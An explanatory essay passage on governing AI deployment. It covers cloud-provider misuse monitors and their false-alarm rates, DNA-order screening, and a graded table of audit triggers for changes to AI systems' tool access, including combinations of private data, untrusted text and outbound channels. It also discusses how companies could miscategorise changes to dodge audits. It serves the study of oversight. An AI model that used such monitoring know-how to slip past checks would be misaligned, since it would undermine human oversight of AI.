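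Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that many AI systems run on, could watch for misuse by checking who their customers are, scanning some activity for dangerous content, or looking for unusual patterns of computing. But false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose 10 of a cloud company's 100,000 customers are using AI to prepare attacks, and a monitor flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. The monitor would flag about 1,009 customers, only nine of whom are preparing attacks.

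Combining independent signals greatly reduces false alarms. If staff investigate only customers flagged by both a content monitor and a computing monitor with the same error rates, they get about 18 alarms, eight of them correct. Goemans and colleagues also think the methods are most promising together. Real signals won't be fully independent, because a legitimate security firm may trigger both monitors, so the company would also need to verify such customers. It is still unclear whether this kind of monitoring is legal, affordable and compatible with privacy.

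Some protections don't depend on any of these choices. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether a person or an AI system placed them. Goemans and colleagues call such measures societal resilience and see them as complementing the rules for models, systems, companies, agents and cloud services.

Using so many approaches could spread regulators too thin and create overlapping duties, but Goemans and colleagues argue that waiting until rules for models have clearly failed would leave everyone unprepared. Duties would overlap less if developers assessed what a model could do with foreseeable tools, and whoever connected a tool assessed that particular connection. A small firm might only need to check that the developer has tested its combination of tools, and get help if not.

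### Graded triggers

The obvious objection to auditing every change is that there are too many changes. If a large company makes 400 changes a year to what its AI products can access, even the cheapest of Brundage and colleagues' audits, at $300,000 each, would cost it $120 million a year. The delays might be worse than the cost, because teams might postpone useful repairs or describe a new tool as a minor update to avoid the wait.

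This is a good argument against auditing every change to the same depth, but Sharkey and colleagues don't propose that, and neither does the European code. A company can sort changes by how much they could add to the risk, and keep full assessments for those that matter most. One possible scheme looks like this:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Narrower access, or a stronger safeguard | Record it |
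| Another tool of a kind that evaluators have already tested; twice as many users; ten times the token budget | Quick tests, then a full assessment if the results are surprising |
| The first tool that can run code, spend money or contact strangers; the removal of a safeguard | Full assessment before the launch |
| Any change that completes a combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out | Full assessment before the launch |
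| Publication of the weights | Full assessment that includes tools other people might add |
| Six months since the last review | Review of everything the system can access |

Suppose 330 of the company's 400 changes only need recording, 60 need a quick test at $2,000 each, and ten need a full assessment at $300,000 each. The yearly cost falls from $120 million to about $3.1 million. These figures are invented, but the saving will be large whenever most changes are minor.

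Stix and colleagues consider affordances easy to assess and act on, which gives some support to requiring a new assessment when access changes. But the people running Anthropic's tests were wrong about what their models could access, so the company should check that its records match the connections that actually work.

The scheme should also cover increases in the token budget. AISI measured large gains in cybersecurity from bigger budgets, and a rule that covered only new tools would miss them.

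The weak point of any graded scheme is how changes are sorted into categories. A company that pays for full assessments has a reason to put changes in a cheaper category, or to split a large change into several small ones. An outside auditor could check for this at modest cost by examining a random sample of the changes that the company only recorded. If the auditor examines 60 of the 330 and finds none in the wrong category, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% are misclassified. That could still leave as many as 16 misclassified changes, so the auditor should always separately examine any that involve money, code or contact with strangers.
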